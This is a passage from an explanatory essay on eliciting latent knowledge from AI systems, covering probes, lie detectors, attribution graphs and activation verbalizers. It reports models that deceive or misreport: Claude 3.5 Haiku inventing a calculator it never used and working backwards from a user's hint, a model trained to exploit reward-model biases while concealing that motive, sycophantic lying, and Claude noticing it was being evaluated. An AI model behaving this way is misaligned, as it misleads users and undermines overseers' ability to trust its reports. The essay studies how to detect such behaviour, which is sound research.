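The theorems prove that these probes exist, but training might never find them, and a linear probe might be unable to express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which probes training finds. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. The simpler methods sorted the prompts by the added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

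A more realistic version adds a character's opinion. The prompt introduces Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review, it says that Alice thinks the review is positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised probes learned to predict Alice's stated opinion and failed to predict the review's actual sentiment. Supervised probes worked well in all the experiments, so the information about the review was still present.

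In another test, the prompt showed Alice sorting example texts by topic. She sorted them correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The probes were then tested on new texts, on which Alice gave no opinion. When the text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, though they remained accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the other CCS probes only in their random starting values. The simpler methods were less affected.

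Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not have found the model's representation of somebody else's belief. When Alice's opinion is explicit, a probe could succeed by checking whether "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matches the word in her opinion. With an instruction-tuned model, the effect also became as clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically. The experiments do establish that these methods follow whatever difference is most prominent in the activations, as the difference in means did in the two-variable example. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the largest difference between the two texts, their endings, and that CCS assumes without proof that the next largest is knowledge.

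The consistency requirement may contribute little even when CCS works, and most of the method's accuracy probably comes from the paired texts. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS's answers closely matched those of principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation and ignores consistency. They cite a calculation by Scott Emmons that principal component analysis achieves 97–98% of the accuracy of CCS.

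Farquhar and colleagues expect many features to qualify, contrary to the hope that few would. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of those sets of beliefs is roughly consistent, so adding further laws of logic to the loss would not exclude them.

### Models that err for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to give wrong answers while keeping the information needed for right ones, whereas Farquhar and colleagues changed the prompts of ordinary models. They fine-tuned each of eight language models on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions, which made 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and makes a systematic mistake when "Bob" appears. In the addition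 task, for instance, the mistake is to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high, so for 23 + 45 the model accepts 68 when the prompt names Alice and 78 when it names Bob.

The probes were trained only on Alice's questions, and in the hardest version only on the easiest quarter of them. They were then tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's questions. This mimics the situation of an owner who has reliable labels for simple cases where the system behaves well and wants to know about difficult cases where its output is wrong.

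They measured success as the share of a gap that the probe closed:

share recovered = (probe's AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUC of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers, scored against the truth. The ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. On hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method, a supervised probe that reads the activations for both possible answers, reached 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap. When it didn't have to generalize from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89% of the gap.

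This is the closest probe test of the human-simulator worry, because a probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn to read either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give. The two are always the same in Alice's prompts but often differ in Bob's, where a probe that had learned to read the coming output would repeat Bob's mistakes. Probes from the middle layers mostly still gave the correct answer, though probes from later layers sometimes followed the output.

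The choice of layer therefore matters a lot. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer at which a probe did close to its best on questions like those it was trained on. An owner could apply that rule without seeing any of Bob's prompts. But the rule is credible partly because they had compared the probes' answers at each layer with the correct answers, which the owner could not do.

Results also varied widely between tasks. The best method recovered 92% of the gap for the sentiment of reviews, 49% for subtraction and 40% for science questions. CCS recovered 54% overall when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including hard ones and Bob's, even though it was designed to use such unlabelled data. One advantage of CCS was that it rarely followed the model's output.

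The results are encouraging, but it was easier to rule out that the probes were tracking the model's own output than it would be to rule out a human simulator. Mallen and colleagues created Bob's errors with a small amount of extra training on a model that already had the relevant knowledge. They also ensured that the model represented a simple human concept, the correct answer to a question, for the probes to find. And a probe can avoid tracking the model's output by reading an earlier layer. Nobody knows whether a predictor's inferences about what people will believe would also appear late enough in the network for a probe to avoid them this way.

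### Answers a model never gives

Researchers deliberately gave quirky models latent knowledge. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for it in ordinary models, using about 1,700 questions on facts such as who wrote a book or which company makes a vehicle. For a given method of scoring answers, they define a model's knowledge of the fact in a question as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one scores higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal activations ranks answers better than any score based on its output probabilities.

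One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. Two candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", were correct and four were wrong, giving eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by how likely Gemma 2 9B was to write them placed the correct answer higher in 3 of the 8 pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true, and ranking by the probability it gave to "True", got 5 pairs right, while a linear probe got all 8.

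On average across three models with 7–9 billion parameters, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best score based on outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, largely because Llama did well when asked to check an answer. Much of the knowledge the probe found in Llama could therefore be recovered by asking the model to check answers.

A probe can sometimes pick out a correct answer that the model fails to generate. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though it never appeared in the samples. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, but accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

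A probe can rank the right answer highest without giving a usable verdict on whether it is true. The probe gave the right answer, "Volvo Buses", a score of 0.465, the highest of the six, but a cutoff of 0.5 between true and false would have rejected all six. The probe also could not have ranked the right answer unless someone had first put it on the list.

Gekhman and colleagues rank answers to the same question because a probe that judges single answers may only be detecting the model's uncertainty. For example, in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) applied a probe to a small model's activations after just four tokens of reasoning on a maths problem. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUC of 0.84. The model had done so little work by then that the probe was more likely detecting its chance of success than the answer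 itself. Part of that signal is how hard the problem looks, since the AUC fell to 0.77 among easy problems and 0.72 among hard ones. Difficulty can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' rankings, because it is the same for every answer to a question.

Their definition differs from the one ARC wanted. They trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions with known answers, most of which the model answered correctly, and showed that the probe could extract information about new facts. They did not test whether the model uses that information in its computation, which is a requirement for latent knowledge.

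### Lie detectors and role-play

Other researchers train probes to detect lies and deception, usually by contrasting a model's activations when it is honest and when it is not. It is hard to create examples that differ only in honesty. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes, and an adapted version of one, on models playing a part. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, some given as a normal assistant and some as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the same model consistently said as an assistant.

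Most of the probes seemed to do well at first, but they could have succeeded by recognising the instructions, because the true answers had all come with the assistant's instructions and the false ones with a character's. Von Klinski and colleagues removed that clue by placing both the true and the false answer after the character's instructions. They also ran a test in which the correct answer disobeyed an instruction. For example, when the model was asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, its reply was either "(13)" or "[11]". The table gives AUCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe always ranked the false answer as more truthful.

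| What the probe learned from | Separate instructions | Same character's instructions | Correct answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
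| Simple facts stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Simple facts plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe but one scored below chance in the last column, meaning that it tended to score obedient wrong answers as more truthful than disobedient right ones. The exception, which was trained on a single question about whether the model was being deceptive, gave reversed results on several of the other tests. In the probes' training data, honest answers had usually been obedient too, at least to the model's general training to be honest, and the probes had apparently learned a mixture of honesty and obedience.

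The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training included questions where the instructions called for the wrong answer, so its perfect score on disobedience is unsurprising. Its improvement on the characters' answers is better evidence, since it had not trained on them. But nobody can list in advance everything that might mislead a probe. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the disobedience test and on two others like it, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed a character's instructions. Something else was misleading it, and von Klinski and colleagues do not know what.

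Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, also attributes probe failures to narrow training data. With ordinary training, probes on the Gemma 3 models were fragile and seemed to do worse on larger models. After training on text in varied styles, they reached an average AUC of 0.979–0.983 on styles absent from that training, in both the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter models. A probe's training data should therefore vary in everything except the concept of interest, which requires knowing what else might vary.

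### Does one direction cover every kind of truth?

An owner has labels for some subjects and questions about others, so a probe is useful only if it transfers between subjects. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for correct answers generally failed on new kinds of task, though they transferred among several collections of factual questions. Most pairs of truth directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which the study loosely describes as nearly orthogonal (0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees). By contrast, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements generally beat probes trained on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, when both were tested on MMLU.

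To explain such conflicting results, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a model has some truth directions that work for nearly every subject, some that work for only one, and others in between. A probe trained on one subject finds a mixture of these directions, and how well it transfers to other subjects depends on the mixture. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well among statements true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a story or in ethics. They failed on two kinds of lie, with an AUC of about 0.55.

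The first was sycophantic lying, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the second, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks expectations and counts as the lie. In this case, a probe for literal truth should score close to 0 and a probe for meeting expectations close to 1. A score near 0.55 suggests the probes tracked neither consistently.

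A probe trained on all the kinds of truth together did well on every one. So the model may have a general truth direction despite the earlier failures, and a probe trained on only one kind of truth may miss it. This only partly reassures an owner, because the joint probe was trained on labelled examples of the lies that the other probes missed. Ying and colleagues warn that a new kind of deception might evade even a broadly trained probe. They can predict almost perfectly how well a probe will transfer by measuring its similarity to a second probe, but that second probe must already be trained on the new subject.

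They also tested whether the model uses these directions. They added each direction to the activations of a smaller Llama model and measured how much its preference for the right answer over a wrong one changed on factual questions. Most of the subject-specific directions slightly increased this preference, while the general direction slightly reduced it. This may be because the general direction combines several specific ones and only the specific ones affect the output. If so, the probe that transfers best is reading a useful summary that the model does not rely on, and its accuracy is weaker evidence of latent knowledge than it seems.

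Training a model may also change the directions. Ying and colleagues compared a Llama model before and after chat training. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original model and 0.62 in the chat model. Probes therefore need to be retested on each new version of a model.

### What a probe needs

The researchers who built successful supervised probes all had correct labels for at least some cases and could check their results against correct answers for others. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even such labels are inadequate, because they reflect what people know about the world. There is no agreed way to label what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues trained mostly on questions the model had answered correctly, and von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions on which the assistant's repeated answers were right. Both solutions work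 only if the model reveals the knowledge in some setting. Neither can be used for an attack on the SmartVault that no person understands and the predictor cannot describe.

A probe also needs a concept that someone has named in advance. This is true even of CCS, which doesn't need labels but still needs people to write the yes-or-no questions. If a predictor uses some property of transistors that has no human name to predict a theft, nobody will think to train a probe for that property. A probe for "the diamond is in the room" might still detect the theft, but only if the predictor represents the diamond's presence the same way even when the method of theft is unfamiliar.

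Under ontology mismatch, the predictor may have no direct representation of the human concept. The concept might instead depend on many of the predictor's variables, combined differently in different situations. A linear probe would then find the weighted sum that best fits the labelled scenes, much as the linear colour probes did on Othello-GPT, and this could work very well as long as new scenes resembled the labelled ones. A more flexible probe could represent a more complicated combination, but it could also do more of the reasoning itself. With enough capacity, it could become a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude.

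A probe could fit every scene people can check and still give a confident wrong answer about a hidden theft. People would then lack the warning that a poor fit provides.

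## Can circuits show where an answer comes from?

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that carry out one identifiable computation. It shows how the network got from its input to its answer, while a probe shows only that some property can be read from the activations. If researchers could trace this computation, they could tell a direct translator from a human simulator on an ordinary scene, where both give the right answer, without waiting for a hidden theft.

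### Copying activations between runs

The basic test of a route is activation patching. Researchers run a network on two inputs that lead to different outputs and save the activations from the first run. They then run the second input again, but overwrite one component's activations with the saved ones and let the rest of the network compute as usual. If the output moves towards that of the first run, the component carries something that matters to the difference. Repeating this for every component gives a rough map. One way to score a component is

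share restored = (patched − second) / (first − second)

where each term is the probability of a chosen answer. Suppose a reporter gives "the diamond is gone" a probability of 0.9 for one plan and 0.1 for another. If copying one component from the first run into the second raises the 0.1 to 0.7, that component restores 0.6/0.8, or 75%, of the difference.

The pair of inputs determines what the test can show. For example, a predictor has to represent the guard's belief about the diamond. To find a component that carries this belief, a researcher could write pairs of stories that differ only in whether the guard saw the theft, and other pairs that differ only in whether a theft took place while he was away. A component carries the guard's belief, and not the facts, if copying it changes the answer about the guard in the first kind of pair but doesn't change the answer about the diamond in the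 second. The researcher knows the facts of each story because she wrote it, but the SmartVault's owner, with two identical pieces of footage, doesn't know whether the facts behind them differ.

Chereddy (2026), in *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, applied patching to a network that classifies videos of human actions. Each of its 12 layers has an attention block, which moves information between different parts of the video, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes the information in each part. Chereddy gave the network two ten-second bowling clips, a strike and a gutter ball. It correctly labelled both "bowling", but the distance between its activations for the two clips grew from about 75 at layer 5 to over 250 at the last layer. Copying a single attention block's activations from the strike run into the gutter run recovered 38–54% of the final difference, and doing the same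 with a single MLP recovered 42–60%. Chereddy concludes that the attention blocks gather evidence and the MLPs assemble it into a concept of success or failure.

This would be an example of a network representing more than it reports, but the evidence is weak. Any two clips differ in many ways, and Chereddy acknowledges that the circuit may track something like the background. The recovery score can also overstate a patch's effect. It compares the size of the change a patch causes with the size of the original difference, and checks only that the two point in roughly the same direction. If the original difference is (10, 0) and a patch causes a change of (1, 5), the score is 51%, although the patch has moved the activations only 10% of the way. Finally, the definition of latent knowledge requires that the network use the outcome for something, and the experiment doesn't show this because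 the label is "bowling" either way.

### Drawing an attribution graph

Patching whole blocks gives a coarse map. Researchers at Anthropic have drawn finer maps, called attribution graphs, whose nodes are individual features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method. A companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was Anthropic's lightweight model at the time.

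Language models alternate attention layers with MLPs, whose individual neurons are hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a substitute for the MLPs called a cross-layer transcoder. It is related to the sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features. A network whose MLPs have been replaced by a transcoder is called a replacement model.

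The replacement is a poor copy of the original model on its own. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts, which excluded those where the original was wrong or very confident. So for each prompt the researchers add correction terms, called error nodes, that supply what the features missed, and they fix attention to the original's pattern. These changes guarantee exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

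With attention fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of s on t = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the strength of feature s and wₛₜ is the weight of its connection to feature t. The influences on a feature add up to its total input. For example, if a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has weight 0.5, it contributes 2 to that feature's input. The other features and error nodes that connect to "say Austin" contribute the rest.

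A short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so a program removes the nodes that matter least to the output. It typically removes nine in ten, and those left explain a fifth less of the model's behaviour. Hundreds of nodes may remain, and the researchers label the features among them and group similar ones by hand.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on the original model. When Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore used the state to work out the capital, although the graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

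A medical example comes closer to latent knowledge. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked for one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Haiku chose visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active even though the prompt didn't mention it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the most likely answer became decreased appetite, which fits the bile-duct and gallbladder disorders that the model had also represented. So the answer depended on an unstated diagnosis that was present in the activations. That diagnosis was easy to recover, however, because it has a familiar name and the model gave it as soon as it went on to explain its choice.

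### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. They say even these graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Some of the rest is in the error nodes, which have no interpretation and no inputs, so any path traced back to one ends there.

Fixing attention hides another part. The graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. When Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed only that the model had attended to the letter B. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to explain such choices. An attention head, one of the units that move information, gives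 each pair of positions in the text a score, which they break down into pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ × qⱼ × mᵢⱼ + remainder

Here pᵢ is the strength of feature i at the position receiving information, qⱼ is the strength of feature j at the position the information might come from, and mᵢⱼ is how strongly that head responds to the pair.

This showed that the heads were attending to a "correct answer" feature on "1945". Kamath and colleagues tested the explanation by suppressing that feature on the right option and adding it to wrong ones. But when they tried to trace how the model computed the feature, error nodes obscured the inputs that came from the question. An owner would most want to see that step, because a "correct answer" feature could depend on what happened in 1945 or on what people usually write about it.

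A graph can also include steps that the original model doesn't take, or omit steps that it does. This happens partly because the transcoder's training penalizes each active feature based on the combined length of everything it writes. One feature that writes to two layers can therefore incur a smaller penalty than two features that each write to one, much as merging two features can lower an autoencoder's penalty.

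Suppose a predictor infers from a plan that the camera will show a false picture, then uses that inference (the tampering variable) to forecast the footage. In the replacement model, a single early feature for the plan could produce both the inference and the forecast directly. The forecast would be right, but the graph would show no effect of the tampering variable on it. That effect distinguishes latent knowledge from a mere correlation, so the owner could wrongly dismiss the variable. Suppressing it in the original model could reveal the mistake, but only if someone thought to test it.

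### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other computes only the last digit, which is 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Combining them gives 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had reached its answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same parallel features.

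Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process that produced these circuits. Its description of how it added therefore need not be a lie. It explained the sum as a person would have, so asking a model how it knows something can produce a human simulator's answer even when the result is right.

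The case also complicates the idea of reading off a belief. Until the paths join, the network represents "near 92" in one place and "ends in 5" in another, so a tool that read only the first would report a wrong sum. By contrast, when the model computes (4 + 5) × 3, it uses the intermediate value 9 but outputs only 27, which is a very small example of latent knowledge.

The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in text with no visible sum. In references to academic journals, the model can predict the publication year from the volume number and the year the journal began. For volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, swapping the feature for one that adds 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The label "adds 6 and 9" is correct in both settings, but it doesn't show whether the result is a date or a sum. Researchers would have to trace the surrounding circuit to find out. How the model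 recognises what to add remains unexplained.

### Working backwards from a hint

In the same study, Haiku reached 0.8 by different routes in two problems. One required the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed the model computing the root of 64 to get 0.8. The other required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model can't compute that cosine directly, but the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and gotten 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Lindsey and colleagues traced this figure to the user's 4 and the 5 that the model was about to multiply by, since 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Suppressing the features for either number moved the answer away from 0.8.

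Here circuits did what the SmartVault's owner needs: they distinguished an answer the model calculated from one based on what a person believed. When the researchers also changed the result the user claimed, the model's working for the cosine always led to the new result, while the square root stayed correct. This test required no access to the activations, so the graph was not the only way to detect the difference. An owner could use similar tests for deceptions that people know how to stage, but not for an attack that nobody understands, because they would not know what to change.

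The model may also have had no belief about the cosine for a reporter to find, because it may never have calculated it. When the user gave no result, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. Lindsey and colleagues can't rule out a calculation that their method missed. But if there was none, a tool that returned 0.8 would be reporting the user's belief as the model's. The researchers also couldn't explain why the model used the hint, because that depended on attention, which these graphs treat as fixed.

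### Knowing that bananas are yellow

A model may also use different mechanisms to state a fact and to judge whether a statement of it is true. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered yes, but switched to no when they replaced "yellow" with "red". They found that one group of attention heads responds when the colour and the object go together, and another responds when they clash. Weakening a "yellow" feature and strengthening a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. They had expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

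The same heads seem to check arithmetic. For "18+5=23?", the model appeared to recognise that the numbers fit a sequence rising in fives, without first computing the sum. Changing its answer from no to yes also took a stronger intervention than changing it from yes to no. Kamath and colleagues suggest that the model may accept a statement only if several checks succeed, but may reject it if one clearly fails.

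The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports that the mechanisms for knowing that bananas are yellow and for confirming the statement are not connected. This goes beyond the evidence in the original study, which calls its conclusion preliminary and traces only the second mechanism. The two may be connected, because the heads that check the statement need features for bananas and colours, and the model may use the same features when it names the colour itself. The Decoder also quotes Josh Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers, comparing a model to a book that praises pizza on one page and pasta on another, so it makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks. The comparison fits the SmartVault less well, because the predictor there has to combine whatever it has inferred into one forecast.

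Even so, the banana case is a problem for anyone who trains a reporter on yes-or-no questions. The reporter could learn to read the checking heads, which register whether a statement fits, and reveal little about the part of the network that produces the forecast. Contrast-consistent search carries the same risk because it also works on finished statements.

### MechELK

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, a preprint from May, combine patching with sparse autoencoders in a procedure meant specifically for eliciting latent knowledge from language models. To locate the knowledge, they compare the features that are active when the question is followed by the correct answer with those active for wrong answers, and keep the 20 that differ most. They use patching to choose the layer where copying activations from the correct-answer prompt raises the probability of that answer most.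 To verify each feature, they push the activations a small distance ε in its direction, then the same distance the other way, and compute

score = [P(correct answer after +ε) − P(correct answer after −ε)] / 2ε

They discard features that score 0.15 or less. To elicit the knowledge, they add a weighted combination of the remaining features' directions to the model's activations and have the model generate an answer.

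Park and colleagues report an average accuracy of 84.7% on a test of common misconceptions, a set of quirky models and scenarios about deceptive AI, compared with 78.5% for contrast-consistent search. They also report finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive.

These numbers don't show that the procedure elicits anything, because the published algorithm takes the correct answer to every question as an input. Strengthening the features that make an answer more likely should make the model give that answer more often, whether or not the model knew the answer was true. If someone ran the same steps with a wrong answer, any feature that raised that answer's probability enough would pass the verification test, and by the preprint's argument the model would then have latent knowledge of something false. The SmartVault's owner couldn't use the procedure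 to find out whether the diamond was there, because they would already need to know that to run it.

The reported figures are also inconsistent. Across the six results in the main table, MechELK averages 83.4% and contrast-consistent search averages 74.0%, a larger advantage than the one in the abstract. The preprint describes a fall in false positives from 28.4% to 12.7% as a 34% reduction, but it is a 55% reduction. An independent replication would be informative only if the directions were learned from one set of questions and tested on others without supplying the answers.

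Attribution graphs have had more outside scrutiny. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. This work shows that others can use the method, but a replicated graph may still differ from what the original network does.

### Naming the parts

For each graph, a skilled person has to read the passages that activate the features and decide which features to group, and the simplified diagrams reflect those decisions. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before running the suppression tests, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. But they could choose which prompts to write about, whereas an owner has to judge whatever plan the search produces.

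It also helps to know what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues found a circuit for a motive that a model had learned to conceal, but they already knew the motive was there, because other researchers had trained the model to exploit known biases in the systems that score answers during training. A feature for those biases was active in all 100 test conversations, but in only 1 of 100 when the same text appeared without the conversation format. Suppressing the bias-related features reduced the chance that the model would add an unrequested verse about its own poem from about 48% to 12%.

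Wrong labels would undermine even a complete graph. If a reporter's answer came from a feature for the light in front of the camera lens, but that feature was labeled just "diamond", a human simulator's graph would look like a direct translator's. Tracing the feature back to its inputs could reveal the mistake, but the owner would need correct labels for those inputs too.

Ontology mismatch makes this harder. Texas, preeclampsia and "a number ending in 5" are concepts that people already have. A variable with no human counterpart might appear in a graph as a feature that activates on passages with nothing obvious in common, or it might be left in the error nodes. A graph could still show that an unnamed feature had a large effect on the forecast, which no probe for a named concept would reveal. An owner could then reject any plan whose forecast depended on a feature that nobody could explain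 and that ordinary forecasts didn't use, much as explanation-based anomaly detection proposes. The owner would have reason to be suspicious but still wouldn't know whether the diamond was in the room.

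## Can activations be put into words?

People still have to name the parts of even a complete graph. An activation verbalizer automates this step. It is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in ordinary sentences. In ARC's terms, it is a more flexible reporter than a probe because nobody has to choose a concept in advance. But because it can write anything, its descriptions can be wrong. A statement in a description that its source does not support is called a confabulation.

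### Training on questions with known answers

In 2024, Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations. They collected activations from conversations in which a model had followed an instruction, such as to act like a pirate. They then trained a second model to answer questions about these activations, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", for which the right answers were known from the instruction.

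Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on a wider mix of about a million examples. Besides questions about instructions, the mix included yes-or-no questions about texts and a task of predicting the words just before or after the activations. To show the oracle an activation v from the target model, they add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder in the prompt, after scaling it to the same length:

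h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

They tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One of these models gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On two of the three kinds of secret tested, the oracles also did at least as well as methods that use only the target model's output, such as having it complete a sentence that begins "The secret is".

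Researchers can only write training questions where they know the answers, so this design shares the weakness of the reporter ARC first considered.

### Training on reconstruction

Natural language autoencoders need no labelled questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a study Anthropic published in May, train two models together. The verbalizer reads an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If ĥ(z) is its attempt, the verbalizer's reward is

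reward = −‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

All the activations have length 1. If an attempted reconstruction does too, the squared distance between the two is 0 when they point in the same direction and 2 when they are perpendicular.

Both models start as copies of the target. The verbalizer hasn't been trained on activations in place of words, so at first it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give both models a warm start before the main training. They cut texts off at random points and record the target's activation at each cut. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the same text and summarizes what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

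Reinforcement learning follows. The verbalizer writes descriptions of new activations, the reconstructor's error scores them, and training makes the better-scoring descriptions more likely. The reconstructor meanwhile learns to get closer to the activation from whatever the verbalizer wrote. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure progress by the share of variation explained:

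share explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error when always guessing the mean activation)

The warm start typically brings this to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning to 0.6–0.8.

The reward doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while their reconstruction scores kept rising.

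### What the descriptions have uncovered

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the verbalizer's descriptions had referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly named the language the model was about to use and rarely named others. The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language, and they then found such examples. These descriptions are good evidence that a verbalizer's output can reflect what the target has inferred, because someone who had read only the English message would have had little reason to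 think of Russian.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports an audit of the model whose concealed motive appeared in the circuit research, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers. AI agents investigated the model and succeeded if they identified the motive behind its odd habits. Without access to the training data, agents with the autoencoder succeeded only 12–15% of the time, but agents with other interpretability tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

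The source of the successful clues is less clear. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the verbalizer from a copy of the audited model, which had learned about the biases from documents describing an invented Oxford study. Some of the verbalizer's descriptions named the study. The verbalizer might have read this from the activation, or the activation might have triggered something stored in the verbalizer's own weights. It was probably not just reciting, because the descriptions depended on the layer. Autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the idea of exploiting them. An auditor can use a true clue wherever it comes from, but the source matters to someone who wants to know what the model was computing at that moment.

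The most widely useful result may be about whether a model notices that it is being tested, since AI developers want to know whether it behaves well only for that reason. On 26% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, the descriptions showed signs that Claude was aware of being evaluated, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In a test of whether the model would do damage while writing code, the figure was 16%, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

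These percentages depend on a counting rule. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript if even one showed awareness. If the points were independent, a rate of 0.6% per description would flag 26% of transcripts (1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 0.26). The same rule applied to ordinary use, so the difference is still informative. But real programming sessions make a fairer comparison than general conversation. In those sessions, the rule flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both about designing evaluations.

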